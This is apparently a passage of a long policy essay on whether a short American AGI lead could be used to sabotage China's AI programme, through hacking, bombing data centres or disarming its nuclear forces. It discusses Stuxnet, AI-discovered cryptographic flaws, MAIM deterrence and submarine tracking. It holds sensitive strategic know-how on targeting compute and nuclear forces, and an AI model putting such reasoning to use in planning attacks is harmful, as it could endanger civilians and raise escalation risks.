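Stuxnet also came up in an exchange between Gwern and a reader who found Gwern's view of American officials too pessimistic. The reader, who was not a China hawk, guessed that the hawks expect AGI to let democracies disarm China without millions of deaths. It seemed naive to the reader to think that the people behind Stuxnet would lack the imagination or the will to use weapons made with AGI.

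Gwern thought Stuxnet proved the opposite. It had few targets and killed nobody, yet it needed the personal involvement of two presidents and was nearly cancelled. The United States and Israel then failed to use the delay to settle the matter, either by invading or by keeping Iran's nuclear programme permanently hacked. Iran kept the ability to build a bomb, and became angrier and more suspicious in the negotiations that came closest to stopping it. Gwern added that the planners should have known somebody would eventually find the worm, and asked what they had meant to do then.

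The reader answered that Stuxnet hadn't stopped Iran, but that if American officials had a button that would destroy all of China's long-range weapons and large computing clusters, they would "pound that button". The reader asked whether Gwern believed that a year's lead was too short to build the button, or that nobody would press it. Gwern replied that if Stuxnet wasn't decisive, a hesitant decision to use it was no evidence about the use of a decisive weapon.

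Gwern is right about the evidence. Stuxnet shows that presidents will approve sabotage in peacetime if it is secret and bloodless and the victim can do little to retaliate. China could retaliate, since it has nuclear weapons and capable hackers, and officials were cautious even with weaker targets. One former intelligence official told Sanger, "We've considered a lot more attacks than we have gone ahead with."

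The reader's question is still a good one, because Stuxnet is very weak evidence of what AGI could do. A leader might hesitate to use a tool that would delay the rival by three months but be much keener on one that would delay it by two years. The button in the exchange would also have to disarm a nuclear power, which is a far bigger task than stopping an AI programme. For hacking alone, the issue is how much stronger the new tools would be than Stuxnet.

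### What AI can already do

AI now finds security flaws well enough to worry governments. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI then said that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had an unreleased model that found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are keeping their methods secret and will move their own systems to other cryptography by mid-2027. They can move to newer standards from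 NIST, the US standards agency, that are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these standards are unaffected, according to CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*.

Earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, it cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) puts the computing cost at around $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme before anyone relied on it.

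Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. RSA is a common system for encrypting and signing data, and some equipment still uses the old 1024-bit key length. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The result would therefore pose little threat to an AI programme with modern equipment, though an old device on the edge of its network might be vulnerable.

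In all these cases, the people who found the flaws helped the defence. A government that wanted to attack China would instead have to keep them secret, leaving its own banks and hospitals exposed to anyone else who found them. Two American companies found cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a Chinese company a few months behind may soon find some too.

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can help attackers, who can study it to learn what it repairs and then go after anybody who hasn't installed it. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, and its developers rushed out fixes on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported. Within five days, attacks had succeeded against deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders mostly stayed ahead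 of the attackers, helped by emergency measures at some large sites.

China's models are also catching up at hacking, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 had lagged. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on one hacking test, up from K3's 33%, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. With that material included, the score was 90.5%, according to The Next Web. Such tests measure isolated skills, and a high score doesn't mean that a model could run a campaign against a defended network. But the follower would have capable AI for both defence and attack well before it had AGI.

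### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders has no single answer. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

Several of Lohn's arguments favour the defender when the target is a rival's AI programme. The follower designs its own network, can watch everything that happens on it and can build in spare capacity. Attackers choose when and where to strike and need only one success to get in, but one success won't stop a programme that several companies run at many sites.

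Slayton compares the contest to a hunt in which both sides look for the same hidden flaws, one to exploit them and the other to repair them. In a large system, the defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. An AGI lead would help most in this search, because the leader's AGI could find flaws that the follower's weaker models miss. But the follower has full access to its own software, and flaws it repairs stay repaired.

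AGI would also make hacking cheaper. Slayton concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides. Millions of AGI instances would supply plenty of that labour. They would be less help with knowledge that isn't on any computer. To damage Iran's centrifuges, the attackers needed spies to find out how engineers ran the plant. An attack on a data centre's cooling would also need spies to gather such details. A training run consists of software and data, so AGI could do much more of the work of attacking one.

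The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation reduces the other two. Aanonsen describes this argument and a reply from Jason Healey, who thinks states have achieved little because they haven't yet been willing to risk more. Healey notes that attackers can hit many systems at once and that the effects of repeated attacks add up.

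Healey may be right about what is possible, but the leader would be in the position that Maschmeyer warns about. It would need speed because the window is short, and intensity to stop a national programme, so it would probably have to give up some control. Stuxnet spread beyond its target even though its makers spent years developing it. Malware from a hurried campaign might spread to Chinese hospitals or to the networks of American allies.

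How much repeated attacks delay the follower also depends on whether its defences improve faster than the leader's AGI. Suppose the first attack delays the follower by three months, and each later one causes half the delay of the one before because the follower has improved its defences. The delays are then 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and even an endless series would total only six months. If the leader's AGI improves as fast as the follower's defences, each attack might still cause a three-month delay, and the leader could hold the follower back for as long as it managed a successful attack every three months.

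Sabotage that delayed the follower by six months would double a six-month lead. The strongest argument for it is that, if AGI sped up research a great deal, the leader could use the extra time to pull much further ahead. Without such a speed-up, the leader would be in much the same position half a year later, but the follower would have better security and a grievance.

### Networks without a connection

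Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, disagrees with those who expect AGI to make every network indefensible. He accepts that hacking is the field in which AGI could most plausibly outdo humans by a wide margin, but he argues that the protections important systems already have against human hackers would also limit an AGI. The main one is the air gap, which keeps a network physically separate from the internet. Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around it. He also points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but never managed to disable Ukrainian society.

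Isolating a network doesn't make it safe. Natanz had an air gap, and Stuxnet crossed it. The attackers relied on people with access to the plant, some of them spies and others unwitting, who carried the worm in on thumb drives. One of the planners told Sanger that "there is always an idiot around" who doesn't think about the drive in their hand.

Weisiger's word "reliable" is still apt. An attack across an air gap needs a person in the right place, and the attackers can't easily send new instructions or find out what happened. Running a million more AGI instances doesn't give the leader another human agent inside the building. The leader could recruit people and plant access years before it had AGI, but the follower might have replaced those staff and machines by the time the leader had it.

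Isolating its programme would slow a follower down, because its researchers would have to work on site, bring in software and data through slow checks, and do without outside services. A company can't isolate the models it sells to customers, though a government could isolate the training of the next one. Fear of hacking might therefore slow the Chinese programme somewhat even if the leader never attacked, without giving China a reason to retaliate. A known attack would probably make China isolate its best laboratories, which would slow them somewhat and leave the leader much less able to see what they were doing.

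Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists further ways the United States could protect its AI facilities: hiding, dispersing and hardening them, and building in redundancy. China could do the same. Dispersal makes training less efficient, but it reduces the share of compute that any one attack can disable (p in the formula above).

### Retaliation

The leader has more to lose from a hacking war than the follower. Sanger wrote in 2012 that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's. Obama worried that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, others could justify their own attacks. Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might respond to Stuxnet by attacking American power grids, perhaps with a modified copy of the worm.

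China could do serious harm without matching an American AGI. It could ignore the well-defended American laboratories and attack water companies, hospitals and small manufacturers, many of which can't afford good security staff. It could also attack the American AI programme itself. If hacking set each side back three months, the gap between them would stay the same, but the United States would have lost three months of using its lead.

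A careful leader would therefore use its AGI to strengthen its own defences first. Many instances could look for flaws and write repairs quickly, but owners would still have to test and install them, and some old equipment would need replacing. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the most capable companies at this work, have given themselves until mid-2027 to change their own systems. That is about half a year, which is as long as the whole lead might last. The United States would have to either attack while its own networks were still exposed or wait until its defences were ready and risk losing its chance to attack.

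If the United States kept its sabotage secret, China might blame bad luck and not retaliate. Iran blamed itself for a time for the failures that Stuxnet caused, but Chinese engineers would have Stuxnet in mind, and strange failures soon after an American announcement of AGI would make them suspicious. They might even suspect sabotage when a training run had failed for ordinary reasons, and China could then retaliate for something the United States hadn't done.

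If China led, the American programme would in some ways be an easier target than China's. Private companies run it, a few very large sites hold much of its compute, and a democracy would find it harder to cut its researchers off from the outside world. But the United States also has more hardware to help it recover. A Chinese government that wanted to keep its lead quiet might well prefer to keep spying rather than sabotage the programme, since the first obvious act of sabotage would give Washington a reason to treat the contest as a national emergency.

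## Bombing the rival's data centres

Bombing a rival's data centres could delay it for longer than malware would. A hacked data centre may be running again within weeks, but a bombed one needs new buildings, power equipment and chips, and a rival that is short of chips could wait a long time for them. Bombing also needs less preparation, because the United States already has the missiles and aircraft. But the United States couldn't deny the attack, the attack would kill people, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

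The United States could bomb Chinese data centres today and chooses not to, so a lead in AGI would make an attack more likely only if it changed what an attack could achieve or how much the government wanted one. AGI might help to pick targets and plan routes through air defences. It would probably have a larger effect on motive, because officials who had watched AGI at work for three months would know much more clearly which capabilities they didn't want China to have.

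### The logic of a preventive attack

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. An American strike on Chinese data centres would be preventive, because the danger would be what China might do a year later with its own AGI.

Promises don't remove this fear. China could promise never to use AGI against the United States, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong enough to break it. The formal theory of preventive war starts from this inability to make binding promises and predicts that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

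A simplified version shows why the length of the delay matters so much. Suppose the two countries get their way in disputes roughly in proportion to their power. The leader gets a share p of what is at stake while it alone has AGI, and a smaller share q once the follower has it too. If V is the value of everything at stake over the next T years, a strike that delays the follower by d years is worth making only if:

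(p − q) × V × d ÷ T > c

Here c is the expected loss from the strike, including retaliation. If a Chinese AGI would cut the American share from 80% to 50%, a strike that prevented it for good would gain the United States 30% of V. If the next 20 years matter and the strike delays China by only one year, the gain is 1.5% of V, while the risk of retaliation is about the same.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a working paper for RAND. They used four variables:

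1. The shift in power that leaders expect. They have more reason to attack if they think it will be large, fast and hard to reverse.
2. How well an attack would work, compared with other ways of stopping the rival.
3. What the attack would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. An official who regards war over Taiwan as inevitable may think that an attack only brings the date forward. The same goes for one who expects a stronger China to make intolerable demands.

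Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they found that preventive war was more likely to be the leader's attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than a rival's attempt to prevent one. One likely reason is that the leader already has a working system, while a government without AGI has to act on a forecast of what AGI will do. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the finding but refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war, a term that also covers strikes that don't escalate into war.

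An attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first, according to passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the pressure to attack falls because the side that is behind has time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that explaining to policymakers how powerful AGI could be may therefore make an attack more likely. RAND's exercises with a fictional AGI crisis give this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

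American officials who expect their lead to be permanent have no need to bomb China's data centres. If they expect China to catch up, they have to expect a rebuilt Chinese programme to catch up too, a little later. An attack makes most sense for a leader that needs one more year to become unbeatable, and it is hard to see how officials could be confident that they were in that position.

China, by contrast, has most reason to attack if it believes that an American lead would be permanent, and it would want to attack before that lead was established. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that the assumptions which justify racing also raise the risk of a war between great powers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist quoted in Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?*, says that to launch such an attack, a state would have to be "almost absolutely certain" that it was finished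 if the other side got AGI first, with no chance of following quickly and probably with no working nuclear deterrent. By that standard, China would probably hold back, because its laboratories have followed quickly so far.

### The proposal to study strikes on China

Jacob Stokes has brought the idea into the Washington policy debate. In a CNAS paper, he recommends that officials rehearse an American intervention against China's AGI programme, to learn what would justify one and how it might work. If China were about to build AGI first, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough, he thinks the US government should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and pre-emptive military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what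 intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

Stokes considers an America that is about to lose the race, while Gwern asked what America would do after winning it. An America that was behind might see a strike as its last chance, but it would have to act before China could use AGI to defend itself. A leader would have its own AGI to fall back on, so it could wait to see whether China's system was as dangerous as it feared. Someone could therefore accept Stokes's argument for planning and still think that a leader should leave Chinese data centres alone.

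The arms analyst William Hartung, of the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, rejects strikes altogether. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over how China might or might not use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection that future use is uncertain applies to every preventive attack, including some that people now defend, so it doesn't settle the matter. His warning about war is harder to answer. But Stokes asked for a study, and he listed the risk of general war among the things to weigh. An honest study might well show that the strikes are a bad idea, and a president would be better off learning this before a crisis.

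### A threat against whoever is ahead

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a doctrine based on the vulnerability of data centres, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with physical attacks if necessary. They hope the prospect of sabotage will deter states from making the bid, much as the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

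MAIM works against the leader. Its main trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The leader would reach that point first, and using AGI for research is the most promising way to extend a short lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own, disruption would clearly be justified. If the United States held the lead and cited this doctrine to bomb Chinese data centres, it would be conceding that China had the right to bomb American ones when American AI research reached the same stage, probably some months earlier.

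Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and puts a probability on each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China then carries out sabotage that delays the American programme by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

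Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks delay American development. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they cover sabotage ranging from hacking to nuclear strikes, with the milder kinds much more likely. The chance is still large enough to matter to a leader counting on a year without disruption.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their objections. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for striking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. Above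 all, they warned that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough might attack because of a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their doctrine. They think a recursion is a usable threshold and would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a very large one.

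The weakest part of the doctrine is the incentive to stop. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it attacked. Halting makes the loss certain, while a state that carries on loses the programme only if an attack comes and succeeds. The threat therefore gives it little reason to stop unless the attack would destroy more than the AI project, or unless stopping brings something in return, such as a verified halt on the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja do want verification, and they say that sabotage would at least slow a state determined to race by forcing it to spend money on protection. That makes MAIM more plausible as pressure for a treaty than as a standing threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the present version does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which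 include a clear red line and a believable threat.

The two camps also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr favours protection, because he thinks each side's ability to retaliate after a first attack kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. RAND's advice is better in the long run, since a rival has more reason to strike first if one raid could destroy the target. But protection takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may strike before the work is finished.

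### How much computing would survive

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sites are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. It is harder to learn which site is training the model that the leader fears. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the inventors of MAIM acknowledge. Attackers who couldn't identify the right site could bomb every large one, but that would take many more weapons and do much more civilian damage.

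RAND's figure of hundreds of targets is probably right for the whole industry, including chip plants and power stations, but it may be too high for the sites that could train a leading model. Delaney notes that compute is currently very centralised and fairly easy to destroy. Data centres stand above ground, and a few cruise missiles could wreck the power and cooling equipment of one without flattening it. Hitting ten of them seems feasible for the United States, though it would lose aircraft if it had to fly deep into China, and keeping all ten out of action would be harder.

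Destroying most of China's computing power might not slow its AGI programme. Suppose the programme needs a quarter of the country's compute and the government can requisition the rest from banks, shops and video apps. If an attack destroyed 60% of the total, the programme could continue at close to full speed on the remaining 40%. It would run short only if the attack destroyed more than three quarters. If the attack destroyed 90%, the programme would have two fifths of the compute it needed, and would lose about 11 months of work if China took 18 months to rebuild. Moving a training run between sites with different hardware would take extra time, so these figures somewhat understate the delay.

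Rebuilding could go quickly if the chips were available. In 2024, xAI set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But export controls would make it difficult for China to replace destroyed chips. A leading country that wanted a longer delay would therefore consider bombing chip plants, which take years to build and depend on machines that China can't freely buy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. However, these plants may also make parts for cars, phones and hospital equipment, and some are in or near big cities, so China would find it hard to see such an attack as limited.

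Bombing data centres would do little about model weights already copied elsewhere, and the weights of a finished model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive. An attack after training had ended would reduce the number of copies of the model China could run, but China would still have AGI. The leader would thus have to strike during the decisive training run, which it may not be able to identify. The engineers would also survive unless the leader killed them. Delaney's list of possible sabotage includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, but thousands of capable people work in Chinese AI and much of what they know has been published.

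A follower with time to prepare could spread out its data centres. The RAND study recommends making them dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The industry is instead moving towards huge campuses, which Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect to become high-value targets. A Chinese government that feared bombing could accept less efficient training across scattered sites, or rent computing in third countries. If it rented, the United States would have to decide whether to bomb data centres in those countries too.

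In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran didn't need an advanced air force to do this. Its Shahed-136 drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each and its ballistic missiles about $1 million to $2 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), much less than the interceptors that shoot them down, and it could fire enough of them to overwhelm the defences. The attacks showed that a state would treat commercial data centres as targets. They are weak evidence about whether bombing could stop an AGI programme, since these were ordinary cloud sites within easy reach of Iran, and China's are spread across a continent behind much better defences.

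The more relevant lesson for the leading country may be that its own data centres are vulnerable. China could answer an attack by hitting American-owned data centres abroad. Inside the United States, its operatives could use cheap drones, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it launched them from lorries against bomber bases deep inside Russia. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes AI agents at work in emergency management, transport, banking and healthcare, so the loss of a large site could disrupt services far from it. The electricity grid is also vulnerable. According to Defense.info, grid operators warn that it was never built to absorb the sudden loss of one massive facility.

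### Osirak, Syria and Iran

No state has bombed another's AI programme to stop it, but several have bombed nuclear programmes. The results vary a good deal.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it is doubtful whether the raid set back its weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had been moving towards a bomb without having firmly decided to build one, and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret and better-funded programme to enrich uranium. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to stop it. Defenders of the raid answer that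 a working reactor might have given Iraq plutonium sooner. That is possible, although the reactor was under inspection and poorly suited to making plutonium.

Israel was more successful in Syria, where it bombed a reactor in September 2007. Syria denied that there had been a reactor, and there is no sign that it ever built another. It had depended on North Korean help and had few experts of its own. China has a large AI industry and trains its own engineers, so it is much more like Iraq or Iran than Syria.

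In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. The United States then hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of America's heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz. Donald Trump said the attack had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors also lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it restores a whole programme.

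Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran. On the evidence so far, the comparison suggests that bombing would delay a rival by between a few months and two years. Two more years would extend a six-month lead to two and a half years. But the United States was fighting Iran again within nine months, and it had attacked a country whose air defences Israel had already broken. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq or Syria.

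Some differences between AI and uranium enrichment help the attacker, and others help the follower. A giant data centre is harder to put inside a mountain than the centrifuges Iran installed at Fordow, so if AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, a secret second programme on the Iraqi model would be hard to run. But the follower could keep copies of its trained weights in many places, whereas Iran had to move and hide a physical stock of enriched uranium. And if better methods reduced the compute that AGI needs, a secret programme would become practical just as the open one was destroyed.

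### Escalation between two nuclear powers

Nuclear-armed states have bombed each other without escalating to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. A defender of strikes could add that data centres employ few people, that a night raid on a remote site might kill only dozens, and that the United States could announce that it had no other targets. China might then limit its retaliation to a similar strike.

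China would have less reason to believe such an announcement than India or Pakistan had. The attack would be meant to keep China permanently weaker, and the attacker would be the only country with AGI. Chinese leaders would have to consider that the next wave might be aimed at their nuclear forces. The danger is greater because Inner Mongolia and Gansu each contain both national data-centre hubs and fields of missile silos. The sites are far apart, but an officer watching American missiles fly inland would have only minutes to work out where they were going.

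Chinese retaliation could cause the same confusion in Washington. Delaney points out that if China fired the missiles that can reach American data centres, the DF-41 and DF-5B, the United States doesn't seem to have a way of knowing that the strike was non-nuclear. This might discourage China from firing them. It also leaves China with few options between sabotage and an attack that looks like nuclear war, while the United States can strike China with conventional weapons from submarines and bombers.

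If China led and wanted to stop the American programme, it would therefore probably target Taiwan rather than the American mainland. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Chinese missiles can reach every plant on the island. A blockade or bombardment would cut off the supply of new chips, although existing American data centres would keep running. Because Beijing already claims Taiwan, it might consider this less drastic than Washington would consider bombing Inner Mongolia. Attacking or blockading Taiwan could still bring the United States into a war.

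An attack that only delays the follower has to be repeated, and each repetition also adds to the risk. If each round of bombing carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, five rounds would carry a 23% chance. China would also have more time before each round to disperse its computing and put its missiles on alert. A leader that meant to keep bombing would first have to find a way to make China's nuclear weapons unusable.

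## Disarming the rival despite its nuclear weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that a leader with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. In *Situational Awareness*, he describes a billion automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

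Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to explain how the leading country would deal with a rival's. He suggests sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, much better missile defence, hacking, and swarms of tiny drones. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". His claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive relies on hacking, drones that threaten to kill the rival's leaders and their families, and new biological weapons. Such threats would leave the missiles in place, controlled by people with very little to lose.

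### What a disarming attack has to achieve

A nuclear state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a first attack. A nuclear attack on such a state is close to suicidal, however strong the attacker is. In RAND's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is much poorer. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they still can't safely invade it.

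That last comparison comes from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who discussed AI and deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. They think deterrence will probably survive all three, though they are less sure if AI progresses very fast.

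China has about 620 warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) gives the breakdown by type.

| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in three new silo fields | 320 | 150 |
| Older types of intercontinental missile in silos | 23 | 71 |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
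| Submarine missiles | 72, on 6 submarines | 72 |
| Regional missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |

The other 19 warheads are for launchers that China is still bringing into service. Many of the new silos may be empty. Kristensen and colleagues think a little over 300 of the 475 intercontinental launchers may have missiles.

China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the launchers, so a surprise attack on the depots could destroy many warheads before soldiers had fitted them to missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues expect any attack to follow a period of tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads. An American announcement of AGI could easily start such a period. Kristensen and colleagues also consider it impossible to destroy every launcher, because China can scatter them among tunnels across vast mountain areas.

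### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The leader would have to find every missile submarine and track it until a weapon arrived. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound bends and scatters in a noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that AI could solve this problem. He proposes large constellations of satellites. Some would use radar to spot the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Others would use lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation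 in 2028.

China's small fleet makes the search easier than it would be against Russia. All six submarines use one base, on Hainan island. As a precedent, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for parts of the Cold War, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

But Chinese submarines can stay close to home, where China can protect them with its own sensors and interfere with American ones. China could also deploy decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far from any American vessel. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) adds that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly through water. Tracking submarines with them would therefore require better batteries and electronics as well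 as better AI.

AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train AI on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard.

Horowitz objects that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough, because it can drive away before the weapon arrives. If it travels at speed v and the weapon arrives after time t, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of:

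π × (v × t)²

A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, but only within about 310 after ten minutes. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker. A weapon that could change course in flight would also help. Pimpale suggests firing missiles from submarines on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but parts of western China are farther than that from any sea where an American submarine could safely wait.

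China could respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or attacking the satellites. Nets and dummies are cheap and don't require AI. But Winter-Levy points out that China might not know it needed them. If American AI got more out of data that the United States already collected, China would see no change. A short lead is most dangerous in this case, because the leader wouldn't have to build anything first.

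### Missile defence

To stop a retaliatory strike, defenders have to detect the launch, tell real warheads from decoys and hit targets moving at 20 times the speed of sound, all in less than half an hour. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders intercepted "99%" of about 300 weapons. About half of those were slow drones, and Israel is a small country. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but wouldn't stop Russia's.

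Cost is central to Pimpale's case. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country that builds interceptors goes broke first, but if AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the country that builds missiles would go broke first. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support his conclusion. In his example the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and even that looks ambitious. Production and launches make up 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, so if AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives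 a reasonable example of a part that could become cheaper, a device for measuring a satellite's orientation that can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That might be true of a country ten years behind in AI, but a country six months behind would soon build cheaper missiles and decoys of its own.

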